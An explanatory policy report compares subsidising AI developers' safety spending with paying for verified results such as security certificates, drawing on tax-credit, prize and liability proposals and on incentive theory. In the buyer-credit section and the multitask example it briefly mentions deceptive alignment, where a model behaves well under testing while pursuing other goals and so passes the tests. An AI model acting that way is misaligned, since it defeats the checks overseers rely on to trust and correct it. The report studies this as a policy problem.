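# Paying for Verified AI Safety Outcomes Instead of Safety Spending

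## What does it mean to pay for verified safety?

Paying for verified safety means rewarding an AI developer for a result that someone outside the company has confirmed, such as a working safeguard or a passed inspection. The more familiar policy is to subsidise a company's safety spending, much as research tax credits subsidise its research spending. Both are meant to make developers take more care than they otherwise would, but they differ in the payment basis, which is what a developer must show to be paid.

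Suppose a government has $50 million to encourage a developer to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The government could offer a subsidy that pays 40 cents of every dollar the developer spends on safety until the $50 million runs out, at $125 million of spending. Or it could offer a fixed rebate that pays nothing up front and the full $50 million once an independent assessor certifies that the developer has reached a stated security level, regardless of how much the developer spent.

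The research organisation RAND defined five such levels, SL1 to SL5, in a 2024 report written with the head of the security firm Irregular. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct routes of attack, open to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a nation state has made its priority target. An assessor can certify a level only once someone has written down its requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of such a list for the top level.

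Suppose reaching SL3 is expected to cost $125 million. If the work goes to plan, the government pays $50 million and the developer pays $75 million under either offer. If the engineers find a way to reach SL3 for $100 million, the subsidy falls to $40 million, so the developer keeps only $15 million of the $25 million it saved. Under the rebate, it keeps all $25 million. If the developer spends the full $125 million and fails the assessment, the government still pays $50 million under the subsidy but nothing under the rebate.

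### Why developers underspend on safety

Both offers make sense only if developers lack sufficient reason of their own to protect their weights. Suppose that reaching SL3 would reduce the expected damage from theft by $400 million, and that the developer would bear a quarter of this damage through lost sales and lawsuits. The people whom criminals attack with the stolen model would bear the rest. The work would cost the developer $125 million but save it only $100 million, so the developer would not do it, even though society as a whole would gain a net $275 million. More generally, a company that bears a quarter of the damage stops spending at a point where the next dollar would still prevent four dollars of harm. Either version of the $50 million offer would make the work worthwhile for the developer by reducing its own cost to $75 million.

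Economists call the part of the damage that falls on others an externality, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that taxes could correct for such costs. The ideal tax on each additional unit of an activity equals the extra harm that unit does to others. A payment for safety puts a similar price on harm, but the public pays it. Both have the weakness that someone must estimate the harm, and the $400 million figure above is invented.

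Rehse and Valet (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, argue that developers of generative AI bear only a fraction of what safety failures cost, though they don't estimate how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers have even less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits close some of the gap. In theory, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take the right amount of care, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so a developer worth $10 billion would lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one. Trout also notes that safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it, which gives developers another reason to do less of it.

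AI providers may invest too little in safety even if harm to strangers is ignored. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and the provider profits from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. If customers pay by subscription, the provider captures a share of the gain equal to its bargaining power. If that share is one half, the usefulness of the provider's safety data grows with the square root of the amount of data, and the businesses also do some safety training themselves, then under Tsoy's formulas the provider invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's joint profit. Competition pushes the businesses toward more safety than would maximise joint profit, so the model does not predict underinvestment everywhere. The model also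 leaves out catastrophic risk, which makes it a weak argument for rewarding SL3, though it is a decent one for rewarding fewer toxic or mistaken answers.

### The payment bases

The government could tie its $50 million to any of five things. The table lists them from the easiest to observe to the closest to what the public wants.

| Payment basis | What the payer observes | Who bears the risk of failure |
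|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Invoices and payroll for security work | The payer, who has paid whether or not the work succeeds |
| Safeguard installed | Access controls running on the servers that hold the weights | The developer until the controls run; after that the payer, if they turn out to be useless |
| Assessment passed | An SL3 certificate from an independent assessor | The developer, if it fails the assessment; the payer, if thieves get past certified defences |
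| Leading indicator improved | A fall in how often hired testers manage to break in | The developer, if the rate does not fall; the payer, if it falls and real attackers succeed anyway |
| Harm avoided | Fewer thefts over several years than the payer would have expected | The developer, bad luck included |

Spending is easy to audit, but a developer who receives 40 cents for each dollar spent on safety has good reason to label ordinary IT maintenance as safety spending. Rehse and Valet call paying for inputs push funding and paying for outputs pull funding. According to Invest in Results' *Shift to Outcomes*, governments began moving away from input-based public contracts in the 1980s because these often failed to produce the desired results and left service providers little freedom.

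Paying only for installed safeguards stops a developer from billing for one it never installed, but the safeguard may still do little. For example, a developer can install access controls and then exempt half its staff from them. The payer also has to name the safeguard in advance, so it may end up buying an outdated technique.

An assessment can cover the whole arrangement, including exemptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should, because the risk comes from the way AI systems, hardware and company governance interact, and a test of one component can miss it. But the paper also warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers keep changing their systems. It grades audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026,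 it judged the top two levels not yet feasible. A government that pays based on an audit at one of the lower levels is therefore relying partly on the developer's word.

A leading indicator is something measurable now that is thought to predict harm later. Its weakness is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once rewards depend on it. In Rehse and Valet's example, if a government scored models on whether they avoid certain keywords, developers could train models to avoid those words while still producing unsafe content. Small choices in the measure matter a good deal. Faivre and Cen consider a tax credit for AI companies that compensate artists. A credit based on the total paid would favour a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of artists paid would favour many small payments.

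Paying for avoided harm would reward what the public wants, but that outcome depends partly on attackers, whom the developer does not control. *Setting and measuring outcomes*, guidance from GO Lab, a research centre at Oxford, warns payers about outside factors that affect an outcome measure. For theft of a model's weights, these include whether anyone capable tried. Even a careless developer will usually go a few years without a theft, or without one that it noticed.

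The developer bears more of the risk further down the table. Rehse and Valet count this as an advantage because the developer knows best what it can build. But the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, notes in its review of public contracts, *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), that payers still carry the risk that the provider fails to meet the scheme's objectives. If the developer never reaches SL3, for example, the government keeps its $50 million but the weights are still exposed.

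### A certificate is not an outcome

An SL3 certificate records that an assessor examined a set of protections on certain dates and found that they met a standard. The desired outcome is that nobody steals the weights and does damage with them. A developer can hold the certificate and still suffer such a theft, for instance because the standard omits the route the thieves use or because the protections decay after the assessor's visit. The certificate may also cover the wrong asset. A rival could learn the developer's valuable training methods from a conversation, without touching the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for such know-how.

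Most schemes called "outcome-based" or "pay for performance" pay for something intermediate rather than the final outcome. Kovacs, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *How are pay-for-performance schemes in healthcare designed in low- and middle-income countries?*, classified 41 schemes in 29 countries, many of which rewarded several things at once. Thirty-four (83%) paid for patient visits, 27 (66%) for the quality of the care process, such as whether a pregnant woman received iron tablets, and seven (17%) for health outcomes. The paper gives one reason for caution about paying for outcomes, which is that a clinic has far less control over whether a child is well nourished than over what happens in a consultation. Similarly, AI developers have far less control over what attackers and misusers do than over their own safeguards.

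Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill to license private verifiers, similarly asks each applicant for "outcome metrics" and describes them in the same line as "reasonable proxies" for acceptable risk. Paying for a proxy is not dishonest, and for rare harms it may be the only option, but the payer then needs separate evidence that the proxy is correlated with the harm. In the strict sense, an outcome-based payment depends on harm not having occurred. In the looser and more common sense, it depends on any verified result, and the SL3 rebate is outcome-based only in this looser sense.

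### Who pays, and in what form

Every such arrangement has a payer, a developer and a verifier. The verifier does third-party assessment, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes as outside parties assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI models or systems. The Center, an American advocacy group, adds that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. In September 2026, California passed laws that set up a framework for verification bodies and a public register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

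The payer can be a government or another organization, and the reward can be cash, a tax credit or access to contracts. A rebate is cash paid after the work is done, so the developer has to finance the work first. A tax credit lowers the developer's tax bill, so it helps only a company that owes tax, unless the law makes the credit refundable. Access to contracts becomes a reward if governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, as Brundage and colleagues want them to. This would matter most to developers that sell to the state.

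Insurance works differently because the insurer has its own money at stake. It can charge a careful developer a lower premium, or refuse to cover one that ignores agreed practices, and it loses money if it judges badly. But insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that people have less reason to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a developer whose policy covers the full cost of a theft has less reason to guard its model weights. In Trout's view, insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's checks and pricing outweigh this effect.

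Liability protection costs the state little and is probably the oddest of the rewards. Under the Ohio bill, a developer whose system had been approved by a licensed verifier would be presumed not liable if the system injured someone through a risk the approval covered. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption, so people who are hurt would bear more of the loss. The reason for offering rewards was that developers bear too little of the harm their systems cause, and this reward reduces their share further. It improves safety only if the verifier's requirements increase developers' care by more than the weaker liability reduces it.

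### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the government offers its rebate to ten developers, and nine of them reach SL3. Six would have done so anyway because their customers insisted on it. Those six are the baseline, the estimate of what would have happened without the payment, and the other three are the additionality, the result the payment caused. The government has paid $450 million for three extra certificates, or $150 million each, which is three times the advertised price.

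Nobody observes the six directly, so any figure for them is an estimate, which developers have good reason to dispute. The National Audit Office calls the baseline the non-intervention rate and advises payers to set targets above it, so that they don't pay for results that would have happened anyway. But in 2015 it found that only a few British schemes had monitored their results against any estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

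Voluntary schemes probably make the problem worse, because the developers closest to SL3 have the most to gain from applying. Contract managers call a version of this creaming, where a provider picks the clients most likely to succeed and gets paid for them.

The law can also change the baseline. In July 2026, Illinois began requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A government that now paid those developers just for having an audit would be paying for something the law already requires. It could still pay them for meeting a stricter standard than the one the auditor has to check.

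## What payments for safety have been proposed for AI?

No government yet appears to pay AI developers for a verified safety result. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), in *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives*, reported in September 2025 that no tax incentive tied to an AI security audit had moved past the proposal stage in the U.S. or the UK. There are only proposals so far, and most don't specify who would verify the results or against what standard.

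### Credits for safety spending

Two of the main American proposals would pay for spending on safety. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, published in March 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish the findings, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. Axios reported that the group was pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package because the party had almost no interest in new AI rules. The package became law in July 2025 without the credit.

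The credit may be worth much less than 25% of qualifying spending. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, Haykel imagines a developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent. An ordinary 25% credit would cut its tax bill by $10 million.

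The group wants the previous year's spending to serve as the baseline, so that the credit pays for new research. But in Haykel's example, the 25% applies to all $40 million, so a developer that spent $39 million the year before would earn a credit on the whole amount by adding $1 million. A developer that spent $40 million every year would never qualify, while one that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would qualify every other year despite spending the same total.

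The tax authorities would check the spending and the publication, but not whether the research made any system safer. Haykel argues that publication lets outsiders judge whether the research is meaningful, though the developer would not necessarily lose its credit if they judged it poorly. The group leaves the exact definitions to the Treasury. This gives the Treasury a lot of discretion, because the eight qualifying fields include research on how people and AI work together, which could cover a good deal of ordinary product development.

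*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article by the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, develops the legal case more fully. It combines a credit for safety research with incentives for buyers of secure AI products and a power to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), also included escalating tax penalties.

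They would base payments on spending because nobody can yet measure safety well. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, explains that they would start with broad categories of expense that auditors can check, such as testing models against deliberate attacks, and refine the list as the field matures. They think waiting for perfect measures would only favour spending on capability.

The proposed tax credit for AI safety research is modeled on one that encouraged American drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that these companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed how they spent additional money. Arbel thinks AI developers need a similar incentive. OpenAI, for example, promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but later gave the team only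 1% to 2%. However, a drug company that claims the orphan drug credit must still convince a regulator that its drug is safe and effective before selling it. AI safety research faces no comparable test, so the credit would pay for both successful and failed projects, and no one would find out which had succeeded.

According to a summary on Arbel's website, the draft would require developers to document their safety work in detail. The IRS would evaluate the claims, using its experience with ordinary research credits and any benchmarks the industry develops. Arbel concedes that safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, but thinks it would be irrational for companies to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capability research, which they already have strong reasons to fund. This seems too optimistic, since companies could relabel existing work as safety research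 with little more than paperwork.

### Prizes for safety milestones

In December 2024, Rehse and Valet, writing with Johannes Walter, proposed that the EU pay for results instead. The EU would publish a series of safety milestones, each with a fixed reward, and pay the first developer whose model reached each one. A milestone might be a certain rate of correct answers when users ask for factual accuracy. More ambitious milestones would carry larger rewards, and developers could use any method to reach them.

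The idea is based on how developers finance capability research. Models usually improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, a pattern known as scaling laws. This predictability helped the leading developers raise billions of dollars. Rehse, Valet and Walter hope that paying for milestones would lead someone to find a similarly predictable way to increase safety, though they can't show that one exists.

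A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so the program would measure both safety and performance. To measure safety, some testers would try to make the model misbehave (red teaming), and others would judge how far they succeeded. To measure performance, the program could use public contests such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models through blind comparisons on tasks the public provides. Rehse, Valet and Walter expect both measures to be hard to game because so many different people contribute to them. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence. A board of experts would advise on the milestones and measures. The proposal does not specify which EU body would run the program.

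The EU would also have to set the size of each reward. Only the developers know roughly what a milestone would cost them, and they have good reason to exaggerate. The proposed solution is a survey method called choice-matching. The EU would announce that it intended to commit significant funding, ask interested developers to register, and put two questions to a random sample of them:

- What is the smallest reward for which you would try to reach the milestone first?
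- How much would you pay for state-of-the-art GPUs, the processors that train AI models?

Each developer would then have to buy GPUs at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. The method assumes that developers with more expensive plans also value GPUs more.

Suppose a frugal developer needs €20 million and values a batch of GPUs at €1 million, while a lavish one needs €60 million and values the same batch at €3 million. If the frugal developer claims to need €60 million, the EU matches it with the lavish one, and the frugal developer loses €2 million by paying €3 million for GPUs it values at €1 million. This loss will deter exaggeration only if the developer expects to gain less than €2 million from pushing up the reward.

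GPU prices don't seem to discourage developers from asking for too little, although Rehse, Valet and Walter suggest they would. If the lavish developer claims to need only €20 million, it gets GPUs worth €3 million for €1 million. Only the risk of lowering the reward it hopes to win discourages this lie.

The EU would use the answers to choose a reward. If five developers asked for €20 million, €30 million, €45 million, €60 million and €90 million, a reward of €45 million should attract three of them. Rehse, Valet and Walter advise setting rewards on the high side when in doubt. They acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude to raise the rewards. Collusion would be easiest among the most advanced developers. Khan (2026) counts roughly five of them in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

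Because the EU would pay only the winner, the program might produce one safer model and leave the rest as they were. Rehse, Valet and Walter mention that the EU could require participants to release their models openly, so that others could copy the safety techniques, but they treat this as optional. Developers would also probably have improved factual accuracy, the paper's example, without the program, because customers already pay for accurate answers. The EU would do more good by rewarding something that few customers pay for, such as refusing to help with biological weapons.

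### Tax credits for buyers

Arbel proposes paying customers through an "AI Safety Usage Credit", a tax reduction for businesses and individuals that use safety-certified AI services. Arbel's example is a credit of 10% per token, the small piece of text by which AI companies usually bill. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified service would save $100,000 in tax. The developer would gain by attracting more customers or charging higher prices.

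Foreign developers could also qualify for the credit. Arbel notes that when the United States gave tax advantages to energy-efficient products, Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to meet the American requirements. The credit might similarly influence AI developers that American regulators can't reach. A developer would keep the credit only while its certificate was valid, which would give it more reason to maintain its safeguards than a one-time prize would.

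But the reward depends on sales as well as safety. If two developers hold the same certificate and one sells $10 billion of eligible services while the other sells $100 million, the first developer's customers get $1 billion in credits and the second's get $10 million. The smaller developer's safeguards might prevent just as much harm. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, so total harm could rise if certified services were only slightly safer than uncertified ones and people used them much more.

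Arbel wants the certificate to cover qualities that the market may undervalue, including resistance to attack, safeguards against autonomous misuse, and reasoning that people can inspect. It would also cover resistance to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. This would be especially hard to certify because a deceptively aligned model would pass the tests. Arbel admits that comprehensive criteria may not exist yet and suggests starting with common-sense requirements, then updating them once or twice a year. The proposal does not settle who would issue the certificates. According to Narotzki, the earlier draft would rely on standards such as those of NIST, the American standards agency, or ISO, its international counterpart.

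### Legal protection for certified systems

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026, but only after legislators removed its reward for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original plan. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Each certifier would have written its own plan for judging whether developers took "heightened care", and the attorney general could not have modified that plan.

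The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable. The analysis also warns that certified developers would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of those certifiers.

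In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to weaken the protection so that courts would presume the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October that Fathom planned to return with a different type of legal protection. By July 2026, the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) covered standards for auditors and included no such protection.

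The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence of care, but the audit doesn't shift the burden of proof. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California said when they opposed the bill in 2025, arguing that courts could already consider whether a developer had followed good standards.

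The idea survives in Ohio, where the bill described earlier would give developers a stronger presumption than California's amended version did. Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification bodies, according to PolicyRisk. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from liability. But Khan notes that the proposal leaves unclear whether compliance would protect a developer from a lawsuit or merely serve as evidence of due care.

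### Permits, land, chips and contracts

Governments can also reward security with things developers struggle to buy. *Special Compute Zones*, a 2025 proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would offer AI and computing companies faster permits, help financing power plants, and sites on federal land. In return, the companies would commit to security strong enough to withstand state-backed hackers. IFP argues that a company that pays for such security on its own risks falling behind its rivals.

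The benefit would come mainly from speed. By IFP's figures, the capital cost of a data center is about $11,250 a year per GPU, and electricity costs only 5% of that, or roughly $560. Even free electricity would save a developer little compared with the cost of leaving its hardware idle. However, a developer needs land and permits before it builds, while an assessor can fully test the data center's security only once it is running. The government would therefore have to grant much of the reward in exchange for a promise of security, and check later whether the developer had kept it.

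The United States tried something similar in January 2025, when President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) describes a goal of fully permitting six of them, three each on Energy Department and Defense Department land. IFP judged the order's security requirements too weak to protect the most important technology from foreign adversaries. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

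A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 capped how many advanced AI chips many data centers abroad could receive, but approved operators could get more if they met security standards and other conditions. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Neither this rule nor the earlier offer of land lasted long enough to show whether developers would improve their security in return.

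Government contracts are another possible reward. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which companies that show leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research, but doesn't specify what a company would have to demonstrate. OpenAI's proposal also includes a safety condition for federal purchasing, but Khan points out that it relies on testing methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Khan suggests that the government might start sooner by doing the assessments itself, since there are so few frontier developers to examine.

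## When does paying for results work better than paying for spending?

No government has tried these proposals on AI developers, so the best available guides are economic theory and the record of other programs that pay for results. Whether paying for results works better than paying for spending depends mainly on how closely the measured result matches what the payer wants, and on whether the payer or the payee knows better which work is worth doing.

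### Effort moves to the measured task

Suppose a developer has 100 engineers working on safety. Half protect its model weights, and an assessor can certify how secure the weights are. The other half study whether its models deceive their testers, and nobody can yet score that work reliably. If the government offers $50 million for an SL3 certificate, the developer has a reason to move engineers from deception research to security. It may then earn the certificate legitimately while its models become more dangerous in other ways.

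Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the standard account of this problem. Its main example is a school that pays teachers based on test scores. Critics expect these teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students answers to a statewide test.

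Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero, even if the payee doesn't mind risk. Their example is a building contractor who is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't care how those hours are divided. The homeowner wants the job done carefully and on time, but can measure only whether it is on time. Under a fixed fee, the contractor divides the hours as the homeowner asks. But if the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor spends every hour on finishing on time, because careful work earns nothing extra. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the bonus makes the whole project worthless.

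Real contractors and engineers are not this indifferent, so the effect will usually be weaker. It can even reverse if progress on each task helps with the other. For example, better logging of who uses a model might also give deception researchers more to study, in which case a bonus for security would help both. But if the tasks compete for the same people or computing power, the bonus for one should be smaller the harder it is to measure the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why homeowners rarely write lateness penalties into their contracts, while commercial clients, who can specify and monitor quality, often do.

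They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The government could pay developers for certified security and give grants for deception research to separate institutes. Splitting the work between two teams at the same developer would help less, because managers could still move money between them.

The problem also shrinks if a company's managers already care about the unmeasured work. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that companies should hire managers who are biased toward the goals that are hardest to measure, and then reward them strongly for the others. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that pursue both profit and social impact, and concludes that strong profit incentives don't necessarily mean a company's stated mission is insincere. But a government can't choose a developer's managers,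 so it would be relying on whoever runs the company.

### How much a flawed measure can achieve

Paying based on an imperfect measure can still be worthwhile if the payment is the right size. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying based on a measure other than the payer's true objective generally falls short of the ideal, even when the payee doesn't mind risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes a two-task version that fits the example above.

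Suppose each unit of effort on either security or deception research prevents $100 million of harm. Extra effort on a task gets steadily more expensive. The total cost of *e* units is *e*² times $50 million, so one unit costs $50 million and two cost $200 million. The best plan for society is one unit of each, which prevents $200 million of harm and costs $100 million, for a net gain of $100 million. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer bears none of the harm and does nothing unless someone pays.

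The assessor can measure only the security work. If the government pays $100 million per unit of security, the developer does one unit and no deception research. This prevents $100 million of harm at a cost of $50 million, so society gets half of the possible gain. If the government doubles the payment to $200 million per unit, the developer does two units. These prevent $200 million of harm but cost $200 million, so society gains nothing. A larger payment would leave society worse off than no payment.

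The general formula uses two pairs of numbers. Let *f* be the harm that a unit of each task prevents and *g* the amount by which it raises the measured score. In the example, *f* = (1, 1) and *g* = (1, 0). If the government pays *b* for each point of score, the developer's effort on each task is *b* times that task's entry in *g*, because at that level the next bit of effort costs exactly what it earns. The net gain to society is then *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²(*g*·*g*)/2, where *f*·*g* means *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂. This is largest when

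*b* = (*f*·*g*) / (*g*·*g*),

which is 1 in the example, or $100 million per unit. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the best bonus captures a share cos²θ of the possible gain, where θ is the angle between *f* and *g* when both are drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the payer can get the whole gain, and if they are at right angles it gets nothing. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. Budde adds that the share changes if the tasks interact. In one case where each task makes the other cheaper, it rises from one half to three quarters.

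A measure can also be flawed because it rewards useless work. Suppose the only valuable task is security, but the developer can raise its score just as easily by rehearsing for the assessor's visit. Now *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). The angle between them is still 45 degrees, but the best bonus is only $50 million per point. At $100 million per point, the developer would do one unit of each task and spend $100 million to prevent $100 million of harm. A government that suspects developers of rehearsing should therefore pay less per point.

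A measure that has closely tracked harm in the past can still be a poor basis for payment. Gibbons gives the example of a company whose earnings and share price rise and fall together with the business cycle. A manager whose pay depends on this year's earnings may still neglect long-term investment. Similarly, attempted and successful thefts of model weights might both rise in years when criminals are more active. Paying a developer for fewer attempts would still be a mistake, unless what it did to reduce attempts also made the remaining ones less likely to succeed.

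A subsidy for spending can avoid the distortion by covering both tasks. Suppose the developer bears a quarter of the harm, as in the earlier SL3 example. Without any payment, it does a quarter of a unit of each task, and society gains about $44 million. If the government reimburses 75% of the developer's costs, the developer does one unit of each task and society gains the full $100 million. This costs the government $75 million. If the government instead spends that $75 million on a bonus for security alone, the developer does one unit of security but still only a quarter of a unit of deception research, and society gains about $72 million. Compared with no payment, the subsidy adds twice as much as the bonus.

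However, this assumes that the developer doesn't relabel other work as safety research. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar argument for subsidising fire extinguishers, since people with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires, but fire extinguishers are far easier for an official to recognise than safety research is.

### When the payer doesn't know what works

The main argument for paying for results is that the payee may know much more than the payer about what to do. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide what to do and bases their pay on the project's profits.

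The value of letting the developer choose depends on how much the options differ. Suppose a developer could run either of two security programs. The government expects each to prevent $100 million of harm, but the true figures are independent and follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of $30 million. If the government picks, the chosen program prevents $100 million of harm on average. If the developer knows the true figures and picks the better program, the average rises to about $117 million. Paying for results is then worthwhile if measuring them costs less than $17 million more than checking that the developer did the work. With a standard deviation of only $3 million, the advantage falls to $1.7 million, and the government loses little by choosing the program itself. With three programs instead of two, the advantage grows by half.

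Prendergast's theory also helps explain why studies don't consistently find less performance pay where luck plays a larger role, as economists had expected because employees dislike risk. Of the 11 studies of executives that Prendergast reviewed, three found the expected pattern, three found the opposite, and five found no clear relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more uncertain. These findings don't prove that the payee's knowledge is the reason, but they suggest that risk is not always the main consideration.

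AI safety resembles the Armenian project. Government officials don't know which safeguards will work on the next generation of models, and developers know their own systems much better than officials do. But Prendergast points out that the Armenian manager might also find it easier to doctor the accounts, because local accounting is less standardised. If results become easier to distort as uncertainty grows, the payer may be better off supervising the work. Distortion is a serious problem for AI because the tests are nearly as new as the safeguards. Some carmakers cheated even on emissions tests, which were much better established.

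### Luck and the ability to bear risk

Paying for inputs makes more sense when results depend mostly on luck or when the payee can't afford to lose. In the classic model that Gibbons describes, which has only one task, the best share of the result to pay is

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rσ*²*c*″),

where *r* is the payee's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance due to luck, and *c*″ is how quickly additional effort becomes more expensive. If *r* and *c*″ both equal 1, a variance of 1 makes the best share one half, while a variance of 9 makes it one tenth.

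Budde shows that the losses from luck and from a distorted measure compound. If a measure captures half of the possible gain because it misses a task, and luck halves what remains, the payer gets a quarter. Employers seem to take luck into account. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007), a study of car dealerships, found that dealerships give less weight to measures that depend more on things employees can't control. Many also offer a second or third bonus, partly to make up for weaknesses in the main measure.

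For AI, luck matters most if the government pays for the absence of harm. Suppose SL3 protections reduce the chance of a theft in a given year from 3% to 1%. A developer with the protections would collect a reward for a theft-free year 99% of the time, but a developer without them would still collect it 97% of the time. A $50 million reward would therefore make the protections worth only $1 million more to the developer. Earning a certificate depends much less on luck, so offering the same $50 million for one is a far stronger incentive.

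Developers also differ in how much risk they can bear. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue can spend $125 million on security and survive if it fails the assessment. A start-up may be unable to borrow the money, particularly if the lender doubts it will pass. The government could pay the start-up part of the money in advance, but it would lose that part if the start-up failed the assessment.

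### Trials in Norway and India

Norway's labour and welfare agency tested payment by results on 4,898 unemployed people in five counties between April 2018 and December 2021. It randomly assigned 1,825 of them to providers paid for results and 3,073 to providers paid by the hour. As Hernæs (2025) describes in *Performance Pay for Private Program Providers and Impact on Participants*, the result-based contract paid 20% of the price once a provider had assessed a person and drawn up a plan. It paid another 40% when the person found a regular job of at least half time, and the last 40% if they kept it, usually for more than six months. Providers on this contract could decide how much help each person needed. Under the hourly contract, most people got ten hours a month regardless of their needs.

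The result-based contract had no clear effect on employment. A year after assignment, 47% of people in the hourly group had earnings from work. The share was an estimated 0.4 percentage points lower in the result-based group, a difference that could easily be chance. Hernæs writes that the trial rules out effects larger than one percentage point in either direction, but this seems too strong. Given the standard error of 1.6 points, the contract could plausibly have lowered employment by up to about 3.6 points or raised it by up to about 2.7.

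However, the result-based contract cost the agency 27% less, at about €467 per participant per month compared with €640 under the hourly contract. Some of this saving may not last, because certain providers had overestimated how many people they could place and would have needed higher prices the next time, and a few had bid low to enter the market.

Hernæs suggests that the hourly program may already have been good enough to leave little room for improvement, and that professional norms may have led both groups of providers to do similar work. Differences between providers could also have hidden an effect, because the agency chose them by tender instead of at random. This is less of a concern because three of the four providers with result-based contracts also held hourly contracts in at least one area.

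There were some signs that providers favoured easy cases. People left the result-based program faster in the first six months, but more of those who remained stayed longer. The providers may have placed the easiest people quickly and neglected, or "parked", the rest, or they may have supported difficult cases for longer. One manager gave up a personal bonus because it distorted the work. Hernæs also cites an earlier Dutch study by Koning and Heinrich, in which moving to fully result-based pay increased short-term job placement among people who were easier to employ, but also led providers to select such people.

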